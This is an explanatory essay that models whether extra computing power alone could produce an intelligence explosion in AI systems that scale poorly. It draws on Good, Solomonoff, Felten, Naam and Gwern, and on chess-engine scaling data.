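# Can more computing power alone start an intelligence explosion in AI systems that scale poorly?

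## The question and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that comes from AI systems improving AI. In the classic version, a program that does AI research well writes a better program, which in turn writes a better one. Hardware might also drive an explosion, without any change to the system's code, if a system that performs better on more chips used its better performance to obtain still more chips. It could do this by earning the money for them, designing cheaper ones or running the factories. How far that could go depends on how much the system gains from extra hardware. Some AI systems gain a lot, but others need enormous amounts of hardware for each small gain, and it is far from obvious that those could accelerate at all.

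### Two imaginary systems

Two hypothetical systems start with the same skill, and each has an output of 1 on one unit of hardware. The proportional system doubles its output whenever its hardware doubles. The stepwise system adds 1 to its output each time its hardware doubles.

| Doublings of hardware | Units of hardware | Output of the proportional system | Output of the stepwise system | Hardware added for the stepwise system's latest step |
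|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 11 | 512 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 524,288 |

After one doubling of hardware, the two systems produce the same output. After twenty, the proportional system produces about 50,000 times as much as the stepwise one on the same hardware. The stepwise system still gains a step with every further doubling, but each step requires twice as much additional hardware as the one before. The twenty-first would take another million units or so, and the system would have to obtain them with an output only 5% higher than one step earlier (21 instead of 20).

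That looks hopeless, and for many real systems it may be. Whether it must be depends on what an output of 21 makes possible that an output of 20 did not, which the table doesn't show.

### Good's argument and the hardware argument

The statistician I. J. Good set out the standard argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

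In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) filled in a step that Good left implicit. He reasoned that if people designed the machine, then humans can design a machine that intelligent, so a machine that is better at design than any human can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

Good expected the machine to need a lot of hardware. In his abstract, he refers to "vast artificial neural circuitry", and in a passage that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces, he says it would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with very many parts working at once. But his argument depends on the design improving from one generation to the next, not on the amount of hardware. Without redesign, it gives no reason to expect an explosion.

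Chalmers distinguished this from a second idea, the speed explosion. Suppose that processors double in speed every two years, and that human-level AI systems take over designing them. After the first doubling the designers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the infinite series fits into four years. Chalmers treated speed and intelligence as independent, so running a machine faster does not in itself make it more intelligent. The question about compute is more closely related to the speed explosion, which could in principle run from beginning to end without any change to the AI's program.

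Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of inductive inference, did the most to make hardware central to the question. Moravec was arguing against his adviser, John McCarthy, who, as Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) compared computers with nervous systems, found a gap of about a millionfold, and blamed it for the field's disappointing progress. He drew an analogy with flight, where a strong enough engine can make even a shingle fly, and engineers learn aerodynamics faster once they have bad aeroplanes to experiment with. He argued that more processing power would let researchers try brute-force methods, and that the gains would improve the tools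 that produced them. He expected the early products to be "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement".

That phrase is a fairly good description of a poorly scaling system at the start of an intelligence explosion. But once hardware has started the process, Moravec's kludges improve through better code and better theory.

Two decades later, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He started with the retina, which performs about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 trillion instructions a second, and Moravec expected home computers to have that much power before 2030. He also claimed that AI performance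 tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines, and he attributed the field's decades of slow progress to its computers, which had stayed at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990. His figure for the brain deserves some caution because, by his own account in 2004, his estimate had been one trillion in 1974 and ten trillion in the mid-1980s.

The idea of the explosion used here comes from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost ten million dollars at the time, and that the price halved about every four years. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost 100 billion dollars in 1985 and would cost 100 million forty years later. From then on, the machines would join in the research that makes computing cheaper. An artificial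 community as large as the human one would cut the halving time from four years to two, and cheaper computing would buy more machines. With spending of ten million dollars a year, his equations reached infinity after about 11 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely.

Later writers condensed this into a few premises. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) gives this version: hardware growth will make it inexpensive to exceed the brain's processing power within several decades; once that happens, software for human-level AI will probably follow within two decades; so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) added the final step, from human-level AI to an intelligence explosion.

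Critics mostly attacked the middle premise, since having fast computers does not mean knowing how to program them. Sandberg himself noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 with no equally radical improvement in machine intelligence, and Chalmers thought the biggest bottleneck was finding the right algorithms. These objections concern the claim that cheap hardware produces human-level AI. They don't address what happens once a capable system exists and acquires more hardware, which is where Solomonoff's equations begin. In those equations the machines multiply but their programs don't improve, so the second half of his argument describes an explosion from hardware alone.

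However, it rests on a generous assumption, built into the equations, that research output grows in proportion to computing power, as in the proportional system of the table. In an afterthought, Solomonoff went further, claiming that multiplying a machine's capacity by *n* multiplies its scientific productivity by much more than *n*, because the parts of one large machine communicate far better than separate scientists do. Sandberg also assumed that a working AI's effective intelligence is proportional to its hardware. Neither considered a system that gains little from each doubling of computing power.

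### Definitions

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing power that a system uses or owns, in operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) or in chips running for a given time | A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day |
| Training compute | Compute that goes into creating a model, the finished AI program | A laboratory runs 10,000 chips for three months to produce one model |
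| Inference compute | Compute that goes into running the finished model | The model occupies one chip for ten seconds to answer a question |
| Scaling curve | The relation between the compute a system gets and how well it performs, with its software unchanged | Either output column of the first table, plotted against hardware |
| Scaling exponent | The number *a* in "performance grows as compute to the power *a*" | With *a* = 0.1, performance doubles once for every ten doublings of compute |
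| Algorithmic efficiency | How little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance | A method that reaches the same level with half the compute is twice as efficient |
| Effective compute | Physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency | Ten times the chips and three times the efficiency make thirty times the effective compute |

Moravec described the division between training and inference in 1998. Large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that fits in a robot, would do the learning, and each robot would carry a copy of the result on a modest processor. Extra compute can therefore go to training or to inference, and a system may respond well to it in one and badly in the other.

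A proportional system has a scaling exponent of exactly 1. The stepwise system has no constant exponent, because its proportional gain shrinks as its output grows. Its local exponent is about 0.13 when its output is 11 and about 0.07 when its output is 21. A system scales poorly if it needs a large multiple of its compute for a small gain in some stated measure of performance.

Effective compute is a useful measure, but it can mislead here because it can grow without any new hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an illustration in which training a system to the level of top human experts takes 10^29 FLOP, while a human learns on about 10^24. Matching human learning efficiency would raise effective compute 100,000-fold without any new chips. A forecast that effective compute will grow a thousandfold therefore does not by itself show how much of the growth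 comes from hardware.

### What "compute alone" leaves out

Asking about compute alone means holding algorithmic efficiency constant while the physical amount of compute grows. This excludes new algorithms, whoever finds them, and new data that somebody has to gather. It also excludes redesign by human engineers, although a company that buys ten times as many chips will usually have its staff rework the system to suit them. Forethought, a research organisation, defines software to cover much the same things. Its *Three Types* includes training algorithms, synthetic data, enhancements made to a model after training and every other improvement that is not compute. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds neural network architecture and scaffolding, meaning the ordinary programs around a model that let it use tools or work in stages.

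A larger training run with an unchanged recipe still counts as compute alone, because the method hasn't improved even though it produces a different model. Data that the recipe itself generates, such as the games a program plays against itself to learn, is a borderline case. It counts as compute as long as the procedure for generating it stays the same.

This division gives two feedback loops. In the compute loop, more compute makes AI systems more capable, and they use that capability to obtain still more compute, while the software stays the same. In the software loop, AI systems improve AI software, which produces better AI systems, while the hardware stays the same. Forethought splits the hardware side into two loops, one through better chip designs and one through more chip factories, both slower than the software loop. The compute loop can include either of these, as well as buying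 existing chips.

The loops can run together. A system could use its new compute to search for better algorithms, much as Moravec imagined. The compute loop would then have started the software loop, and any acceleration that followed would not be due to compute alone.

### Poor scaling depends on the unit

Whether a system scales well or poorly can depend on how its performance is measured. A machine that breaks codes by trying every possible key can try twice as many keys in a day with twice the hardware, so it matches the proportional system in the first table if performance is measured in keys tried. But each extra binary digit in a key doubles the number of possible keys, so doubling the hardware lets the machine break keys only one digit longer in the same time. It therefore matches the stepwise system if performance is measured in key length.

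The conversion works for any amount of hardware *C*. The stepwise system's output is *S* = 1 + log₂*C*, so 2^(*S* − 1) = *C*, which is the proportional system's output. A change of unit can straighten any curve that keeps rising, but it cannot make a curve that has gone flat rise again, because more compute then adds no output in any unit.

Disputes about whether intelligence keeps up with hardware tend to run into this difficulty. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent if intelligence had grown in proportion, and the summary concludes that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes proportional returns, but it presupposes a scale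 on which "33 million times more intelligent" means something. The paper itself, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024), asks for clarification of the notion of intelligence behind claims of that size. It distinguishes relative growth, on which a rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 4, from absolute growth, on which it equals a rise from 2 to 3. The stepwise system gains the same absolute amount at every doubling, so its relative gain falls from 100% at the first doubling to 5% at the twentieth.

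For the compute loop, the unit that matters is how much a gain helps to obtain the next round of compute. Suppose that the stepwise system spends all its income on renting hardware at a constant price. If income rises in line with output, the step from 20 to 21 pays for 5% more hardware, about 0.07 of a doubling. The next step needs a whole doubling, so the loop dies out. Now suppose that the system trades in a market where the slightly better trader takes most of the profit, and that the same step triples its income. The step then pays for about 1.6 doublings, more than the next one requires, although the scaling curve has not changed. A proportional system can also fail to sustain the loop. If a translation program doubles its output but customers want hardly any more translation than before, its income will not pay for the next doubling.

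## When added compute would feed back on itself

Let *C* be the compute a system has and *I* its capability with that much compute, measured in a unit that matters for obtaining more compute, such as income per day. For a poorly scaling system, how capability turns into new compute can matter more than the exact shape of the scaling curve.

### One system with one income

Suppose that the whole system does a single job for pay in proportion to its capability, and spends the pay on chips at a constant price. Its compute then grows according to

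d*C*/d*t* = *k* · *I*

where the constant *k* converts capability into compute per unit of time. If capability is a power of compute, *I* = *C*^*a*, and the system starts with one unit, then for *a* below 1 the solution is

*C* = (1 + (1 − *a*) · *kt*)^(1/(1 − *a*))

In the long run, compute therefore grows as *t*^(1/(1 − *a*)). The table measures time as *kt*, so one unit is the time the original system needs to buy as much compute as it started with.

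| Scaling exponent *a* | Compute at *kt* = 10 | Compute at *kt* = 100 | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 101 | straight line |
| 0.05 | 12 | 122 | *t*^1.05 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 2,601 | *t*² |
| 1 | 22,026 | 2.7 × 10^43 | exponential |

A system with an exponent of 0 gains no capability from its new chips and keeps buying them at a constant rate. An exponent of 0.05 changes little. After 100 units of time, the system has about a fifth more compute than it would have had without feedback, and its capability has risen by 27%. Capability grows as *t*^(*a*/(1 − *a*)), so for any exponent between 0 and 0.5 its growth slows over time, even though chips arrive at an increasing rate.

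With proportional returns, this feedback produces exponential growth but nothing faster. *Why AI may not foom*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a loop in which four times the hardware makes an AI four times as smart. If that brings in four times as much money, the AI can use it to buy the next batch of hardware.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, also arrived at very slow growth, but he started from chess. He explained why chess made him doubt Good's argument in a series of posts in January 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). The ratings of chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while their computing capacity and algorithms both improved exponentially. If machine design works the same way, exponential gains in a machine's intelligence bring only linear gains in its performance as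 a designer.

Felten turned this into an equation in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Intelligence takes the place of compute as the stock that grows, and its logarithm is the capability that makes it grow. Over a time *T*, intelligence increases roughly as *T* log *T*. A machine that begins at about 2.7, where the rate of improvement is 1, reaches about 500 after 100 units of time and about 7,800 after 1,000. Without feedback, it would have reached 103 and 1,003. The feedback speeds up growth, but not enough to call the result an explosion.

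He took the comparison with chess seriously because of computational complexity theory, which studies how much more of a goal one can achieve as computing resources increase. Having worked on the theory, he found it very plausible that machine design has the same diminishing returns. This is an expert's hunch, and he acknowledged that nobody can know for sure. He wanted the burden of proof to fall on the people who predict an explosion.

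His equation also assumes that a design of a given quality adds the same amount of intelligence to every machine, however intelligent the machine already is. If the design instead makes any machine 10% more intelligent, the growth rate is proportional to *I* · log *I*. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on such feedback loops, shows that this leads to doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. The paper gives an example of how the extra factor might arise. If *A* AI researchers work on improving AI, and each contributes in proportion to log *A* because they learn a little from one another, their total contribution is proportional to *A* · log *A*. The same chess-like returns can therefore produce either nearly linear growth or growth faster than any exponential.

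### Compute that earns compute

The extra factor turns up in the compute loop if every chip earns money. A firm might run the system on all its chips and sell the work of each one, at a price that depends on how capable the system is. Its compute then grows according to

d*C*/d*t* = *k* · *C* · *I*

If capability never changes, this is ordinary exponential growth. Felten compared such growth to a savings account that pays 1% a year, which doubles in about 70 years but never makes its owner suddenly rich. The firm keeps getting more chips, but they all run the same system, and an intelligence explosion would require capability to rise too.

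With *I* = *C*^*a* it does, for any positive *a*. Starting from one unit of compute, the solution is

*C* = (1 − *a* · *kt*)^(−1/*a*) and *I* = 1/(1 − *a* · *kt*)

Both reach infinity when *kt* = 1/*a*. For an exponent of 0.05, that happens at *kt* = 20.

| *kt* | Compute if capability stays at 1 | Compute with *a* = 0.05 | Capability with *a* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 315 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 1,048,576 | 2 |
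| 15 | 3.3 million | 1.1 × 10^12 | 4 |
| 18 | 66 million | 10^20 | 10 |
| 20 | 485 million | infinite | infinite |

At *kt* = 10, halfway to the time when compute becomes infinite, compute has grown by a factor of 2^20, about a million. Capability has only doubled, and so has compute's percentage growth rate. Most of those 20 doublings in compute come from plain compounding, which would have increased compute 22,000-fold without any gain in capability.

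Suppose the firm's compute is at first growing fast enough to double in a year. Its capability doubles after 14.4 years, again after another 7.2, and again after another 3.6. The intervals keep halving, much like those in Chalmers's speed explosion, so the series ends after about 29 years. But each doubling of capability requires a million times as much hardware. If the firm started with 10,000 chips, it would own about ten billion after one doubling and ten thousand trillion after two. The supply of chips would probably run out before the first doubling was complete.

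When the growth in compute ends, the scaling curve determines the total gain in capability. A system with an exponent of 0.05 becomes 41% more capable with a thousandfold increase in compute, twice as capable with a millionfold increase, and 2.8 times as capable with a billionfold increase. These figures hold even though the equation goes to infinity.

Felten didn't expect this type of growth. In CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first post in his series, he wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that almost every measure of human output has done so over long periods, with annual population growth rising from 0.001% to 0.01%, 0.1% and then 1%. He added that economic growth has been roughly exponential since 1950 and that no growth rate can keep rising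 forever. Forethought cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the population growth rate over the last million years was roughly proportional to population. This relationship is the equation above with people in place of chips and an exponent of about 1. Human history therefore supports the equation as a description of a long period of growth, but for a system with far better returns than 0.05.

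The outcome also depends on how readily compute can earn more compute. If large owners find it harder to use their next chip profitably, growth might follow *C*^*b* · *I*, with *b* somewhat below 1. Compute then diverges only if *a* + *b* is greater than 1, so with *a* = 0.05, *b* must exceed 0.95. Compute would diverge for a proportional system with any positive *b*, but a poorly scaling system adds so little to the sum that divergence depends almost entirely on the market for its work and the supply of chips.

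### Logarithmic returns

A logarithmic scaling curve, *I* = 1 + ln *C*, scales worse than any power law in the long run, because even *C*^0.05 eventually overtakes it. It describes the same stepwise system as before, with a different base for the logarithm. In the reinvesting firm, ln *C* grows at the rate *k* · *I*, so d*I*/d*t* = *k* · *I*. Capability grows exponentially, as *e*^(*kt*), and compute grows doubly exponentially, but neither ever becomes infinite.

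Over any range that could matter, the logarithm is much more explosive than the power law. Under the logarithm, compute has grown a millionfold by *kt* = 2.7, compared with *kt* = 10 under the power law, and capability has by then risen to about 15 rather than 2. The power law overtakes the logarithm only when compute has grown by a factor of about 10^39. An infinity in a system's equation is therefore not necessary for rapid growth, and it does not guarantee that the system will be of much use at any attainable size.

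The logarithm is also right on the border between compute becoming infinite in finite time and staying finite. If capability grows as (1 + ln *C*)^1.1, compute becomes infinite at *kt* = 10, but with an exponent of 0.9 it never does. No experiment on real systems could tell those curves apart with confidence. Forethought concludes more generally that measurements over a limited range cannot establish whether growth will end in an infinity, because that depends on how the curve continues beyond any measured range. It still counts measured returns as limited evidence.

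Some people think the logarithm is the realistic case. The LessWrong essay *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* makes a rough guess that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. On that guess, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 takes 18 tenfold increases. A reader objected that the curves behind this claim flatten partly because people who build tests make them hard enough that systems don't master them too quickly. The guess is also for effective compute, not hardware alone, and it doesn't estimate how much more compute a system could obtain with an extra 50 points. Another reader, commenting on the essay, suggested that within the human range the returns to intelligence vary from less than linear to exponential, depending on the task.

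### Gains that shrink from round to round

In practice, a system would buy compute in batches. For each batch, it has to earn the money, order and install the chips, and start earning with them. Forethought calls the time one round of a feedback loop takes the generation time. It proves that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the generation time can't fall below some fixed length, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

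Suppose the reinvesting firm with an exponent of 0.05 buys compute once per unit of time, at a rate where a capability of 1 would double its compute in one round. After 20 rounds, it has about 89 million units of compute and a capability of 2.5. In the continuous version of the equation, compute reached infinity at the same point. The feedback still speeds up growth from round to round, but compute reached infinity only because the equation assumed continuous compounding.

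In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh doubted that the gains would even stay the same size. He pointed out that most AI systems so far had shown diminishing returns, with easy gains at the start and great difficulty later. A system might therefore improve itself infinitely often and still not get far. For example, if it starts at 1 and gains a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, it never gets beyond 2.

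Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... Its terms also shrink towards zero, yet the sum grows beyond any bound, so diminishing returns don't by themselves imply a ceiling. This is correct, but it does little to support the case for an explosion, because the sum grows very slowly. It takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10 and about 270 million to pass 20.

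These gains are roughly what a system with logarithmic returns gets if it adds one unit of compute in each round. Its hundredth unit raises its capability by about a hundredth. If it doubles its compute each round instead, the same scaling curve gives it a constant gain. Gains can therefore shrink because the system adds compute slowly, as well as because of the curve. Walsh's halving gains imply a ceiling only if they persist however much compute the system adds, as they would on a scaling curve that goes flat.

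Yampolskiy had a separate objection to the idea of an explosion from hardware. He wrote that almost any system performs better with more memory or faster processors, but that this isn't recursive self-improvement, because the system doesn't become better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory rather than buy more of the old kind. His objection holds for the firm whose capability never changes. But when capability rises with compute and speeds up the next purchase, the system does get better at buying compute, which is the only way it can improve itself, though only by a few percent at a time.

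### Naam's argument from complexity

The best-known case against a rapid takeoff along these lines comes from Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer who has taught at Singularity University. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, a post he first wrote in 2014 for the novelist Charlie Stross's blog, Naam argued that the difficulty of most interesting problems rises much faster than their size. He gave the example of simulating molecules. Exact solutions are infeasible for anything with more than a few electrons, and even with the fastest approximations, the work rises as the square of the size. He suggested that designing a mind might be a problem of this kind.

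A follow-up post gave the arithmetic. It defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research and assumed that a designer of intelligence 1 can build a machine of intelligence 2. If difficulty rises as the square, then building intelligence *x* takes *x*² units of work, and the original designer must be able to do four units in one round. A machine of intelligence *x* can do 4*x* units in the same time. The next machine's intelligence, squared, equals that amount of work, so

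*x*(*n* + 1) = 2√*x*(*n*)

and the successive machines have intelligences of 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67. The sequence approaches 4, where it stops, because 2√4 = 4. One of Naam's readers, Paul Baumbart, plotted such sequences for several kinds of difficulty, and almost all the curves that were steeper than linear levelled off. The figures below follow from the same assumptions.

| Work needed for intelligence *x* | First four machines | Limit |
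|---|---|---|
| *x* | 2, 4, 8, 16 | none |
| *x*^1.1 | 2, 3.76, 6.66, 11.2 | 2,048 |
| *x*² | 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 | 4 |
| *x*³ | 2, 2.52, 2.72, 2.79 | 2.83 |

Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless difficulty is linear or very close to it. With an exponent of 1.1 (second row), which could count as "very close", the sequence levels off only at about 2,000 times the intelligence of the original designers.

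The first version of Naam's post gave a different number. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the original wording, in which an AI twice as intelligent as its builders could design a successor "only 70% as intelligent as itself". That figure assumes that intelligence 1 can build only intelligence 1, so an AI of intelligence 2 can build √2, or 1.41, which is 71% of its own level. But on that assumption the builders couldn't have made an AI twice as intelligent as themselves. Gwern objected that an AI could always match its own level by copying itself. Naam's updated version uses the normalisation of the follow-up post. The new AI is 40% more intelligent than its designer, the next is 19% more intelligent again, and the total gain after the first AI comes to a doubling.

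Naam's model also has an exact counterpart in the compute loop. Suppose a system has a scaling exponent of 0.5 and rents compute in each round with an income proportional to its capability. Its capability then follows the same sequence of 2, 2.83, 3.36 and so on. If a round doubles capability, it also doubles the compute the system can rent, but doubling capability again would take four times the compute. In logarithms, each round supplies half the increase in compute needed for the next equal round. The ratio of the increase supplied to the increase needed is the loop gain, and the loop accelerates only when this gain is above one. The stepwise system's loop gain was far below one when its income was proportional to its output, and above one when it was a trader.

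Naam supported his model with the example of the chipmaker Intel, which used tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors. Those processors then helped to design the next ones. Despite this hardware feedback loop, the time that chips took to double in performance stayed roughly constant. Intel's record is good evidence that such a loop can exist for decades without accelerating, but it doesn't show how much of the progress came from the loop. As *Why AI may not foom* notes, semiconductor research budgets grew greatly over the same period, so part of the steady pace came from spending more.

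William Hertling, a fellow author who published a friendly rebuttal in 2014, agreed with Naam that there would be no sudden takeoff, partly because testing takes time. If an AI has 1,000 ideas for improving itself, and each takes 10 hours of training and two hours of tests, trying them one after another takes about 1.4 years. The AI couldn't do much of this in parallel if it already needed all 10,000 of its computers to run. Hertling disagreed with Naam about the following decades, in which he expected hardware to improve so much that the same AI would need only 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. That improvement comes from outside the AI's self-improvement loop, and Naam's curves don't include it.

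### Gwern's replies when only compute may grow

Gwern broke the argument from complexity into steps: the problems an intelligent agent faces are computationally hard, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals, so it earns only slightly greater rewards, so its long-run effect on the world is small. Gwern disputed nearly every step, but many of the objections rely on better methods, which a system that can only add compute cannot use.

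The clearest case is the reply that hardness results describe the worst case. They typically apply to algorithms that must find the exact best answer to every possible instance of a problem, and practical programs rarely need to. A standard example of a hard problem is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Yet programs have solved an instance with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 one had found a route through 1.9 million cities within 0.05% of the optimum. But switching from an exact method to an approximate one means changing the software, which a system with fixed code can't do. If the code already uses approximations, its scaling curve may be much better than the worst case suggests, so it has to be measured.

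Gwern's point about constant factors partly holds. Complexity theory describes how the number of steps a method needs grows with the size of the problem, and by design it leaves out how fast a given machine carries out each step. Careful programming and specialised chips can each bring large speed-ups. The programming counts as algorithmic efficiency, which has to stay constant here, but better chips provide more compute for the same money, which is an ordinary increase in *C*. A chip a thousand times as fast would give a system with an exponent of 0.05 the same 41% gain in capability as a thousand old chips, if the work divides perfectly among them.

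Complexity theory also doesn't describe how much a small advantage is worth, and Gwern's reply is entirely right on this point. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company that removes the last one or two percent of waste from its routes can gain a lot on competitors whose profit margins are only a few percent. Small advantages also compound. In one of Gwern's examples, a chess program that wins 94% of its games against the best human player wins about 99.8% of five-game matches. These effects don't require better software, and they apply to the conversion of capability into resources, which is what matters in the compute loop.

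Naam's arithmetic assumes that every machine in the sequence gets the same single round in which to design its successor. His follow-up post said that the curves also left out the benefit of new hardware arriving over time. In the most important reply, Gwern objected that one could just as well hold the gain constant and ask how much computation it takes. The computation required rises steeply, but that alone does not set a limit on improvement.

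Naam's own numbers support this. A machine of intelligence 4 does 16 units of work in a round. A machine of intelligence 8 takes 64 units to build, so the first machine can build it in four rounds. The next doubling takes eight rounds and the one after that sixteen. The limit of 4 disappears, but progress is only linear in time, so there is still no explosion. If compute also doubles each round, and work is proportional to intelligence times compute, the machines reach 2, 4, 8 and 16 in successive rounds, as they would if difficulty were linear. If difficulty rises as the cube of intelligence, compute has to quadruple each round for the same result.

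The argument from complexity doesn't put a limit on a system that can keep acquiring compute, but it does mean that each gain in capability takes more compute, and for a poorly scaling system the increase is severe. With an exponent of 0.05, the compute needed rises as the twentieth power of capability. If such a system rents all its compute, its loop gain exceeds one only if its income rises faster than that. A 1% gain in capability would have to bring in over 22% more income, and a doubling would have to bring in more than a million times as much. Gwern's examples make the 22% increase believable when a system overtakes its closest rival and takes over the customers, but they don't make the millionfold increase believable, because a system that has already taken the whole market has no more rivals to take customers from.

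## What more hardware did for chess, Go, scientific simulation and brains

Felten's doubts about an intelligence explosion came from chess ratings. Chess is a good test of those doubts because anyone can run an unchanged program with a thousand times as much compute and count how many more games it wins. Weather forecasting, biology and brains matter more than chess, but their hardware and software mostly improved together, so it is harder to tell how much hardware alone contributed.

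### Why looking further ahead costs so much

A conventional chess program looks ahead through its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own replies to those, and estimates how good each resulting position is. This is called tree search because the possibilities branch at every move. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives a simplified example in which each player always has ten possible moves. Looking four moves ahead then means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means evaluating a million. Search depth therefore grows only as the logarithm of compute, like the output of the stepwise system.

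Good programs skip most of the tree by ruling out branches that won't affect the choice of move. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites a 1991 estimate that a chess program needs about six times the speed to search one level deeper. Skipping more branches lowers that multiplier, but each level still multiplies the work. Go's tree grows even faster. After one move by each player, chess has 400 possible positions and Go has more than 130,000.

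How much playing strength an extra level brings is a separate matter, and the answer depends on the unit.

### Elo ratings and the odds behind them

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. The system turns the difference *d* between two ratings into the score that the players should expect against each other, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw:

expected points of the stronger player / expected points of the weaker player = 10^(*d*/400)

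If there are no draws, this ratio is the odds of winning. A lead of 70 points means an expected score of 60%, a lead of 200 means 76%, and a lead of 400 means ten times the opponent's expected score. Predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change them. Ratings are also specific to the group of players that produced them. As *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) explains, a rating of 1,800 on a list of chess programs is not the same as 1,800 among human players, although both lists use the same units.

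Chess programmers long used the rule of thumb that doubling a program's speed adds about 70 rating points. Hippke, who reported a series of speed-doubling experiments on LessWrong, called this "forum wisdom". If the rule holds, how fast a program improves with compute depends on the measure. Its rating grows as the logarithm of compute, since each doubling adds the same number of points. But each doubling also multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by 10^(70/400), or about 1.5, so those odds grow as compute to the power 0.58. After ten doublings, a program that started at 2,000 points would be rated 2,700, or 35% higher, while its odds would be 56 times as good.

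According to *PAWN* (2026), the chess engine Stockfish has improved from an estimated Elo rating of 2,747 in its original version to 3,692 in version 18. The new rating is 34% higher, but the Elo formula predicts that version 18 would score about 230 points for every point the original scored in games between them.

Neither unit is always the right one. Suppose a program plays a single opponent for prize money. If the two are equally strong, 70 extra points raise the program's share of the prizes from 50% to 60%. If it already takes 99%, 70 extra points raise its share to only 99.3%, although its odds of winning improve by half in both cases. Grace suggests that predictions of accelerating self-improvement should probably measure the output in the same unit as the input. In the compute loop, that means measuring extra strength by how much more compute it can buy.

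### One engine through eleven doublings

The rule of 70 points is only an average, because the gain from each doubling varies. For *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)* (2013), Kai Laskos had the engine Houdini 3 play against itself, with one side searching twice as many positions per move as the other. The table gives some of the results as reported by Hippke, with odds and exponents calculated from the formula above.

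| Positions searched per move | Elo gain from the doubling | Factor by which the odds improve | Local scaling exponent of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 512,000 to 1,024,000 | 115 | 1.9 | 0.96 |
| 2,048,000 to 4,096,000 | 79 | 1.6 | 0.66 |

Eleven doublings of hardware alone raised Houdini 3's rating by 1,920 Elo points. Measured in odds, its strength grew faster than the hardware at first and more slowly later. The two grew at the same rate when a doubling added about 120 points, which happened at roughly half a million positions per move.

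That crossing matters a good deal for the compute loop. If a firm rents computers to run this engine and its income rises in line with the odds, each of the first eight doublings of compute pays for more than another doubling, so the loop gain is above one and the loop accelerates. From the ninth doubling on, the gain is below one and the loop runs down. The program never changes, so whether it scales well or poorly depends on how much compute it already has.

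Laskos also found a formula for the gain per doubling: 18,100 divided by the square of the natural logarithm of the number of positions searched per move. These gains shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. If the formula held forever, Houdini 3 could gain only about 1,750 more points beyond four million positions per move, and gaining the first half would take about four million times as much search. That would be a ceiling of the kind Walsh described, but data from eleven doublings is weak evidence that the formula holds forever.

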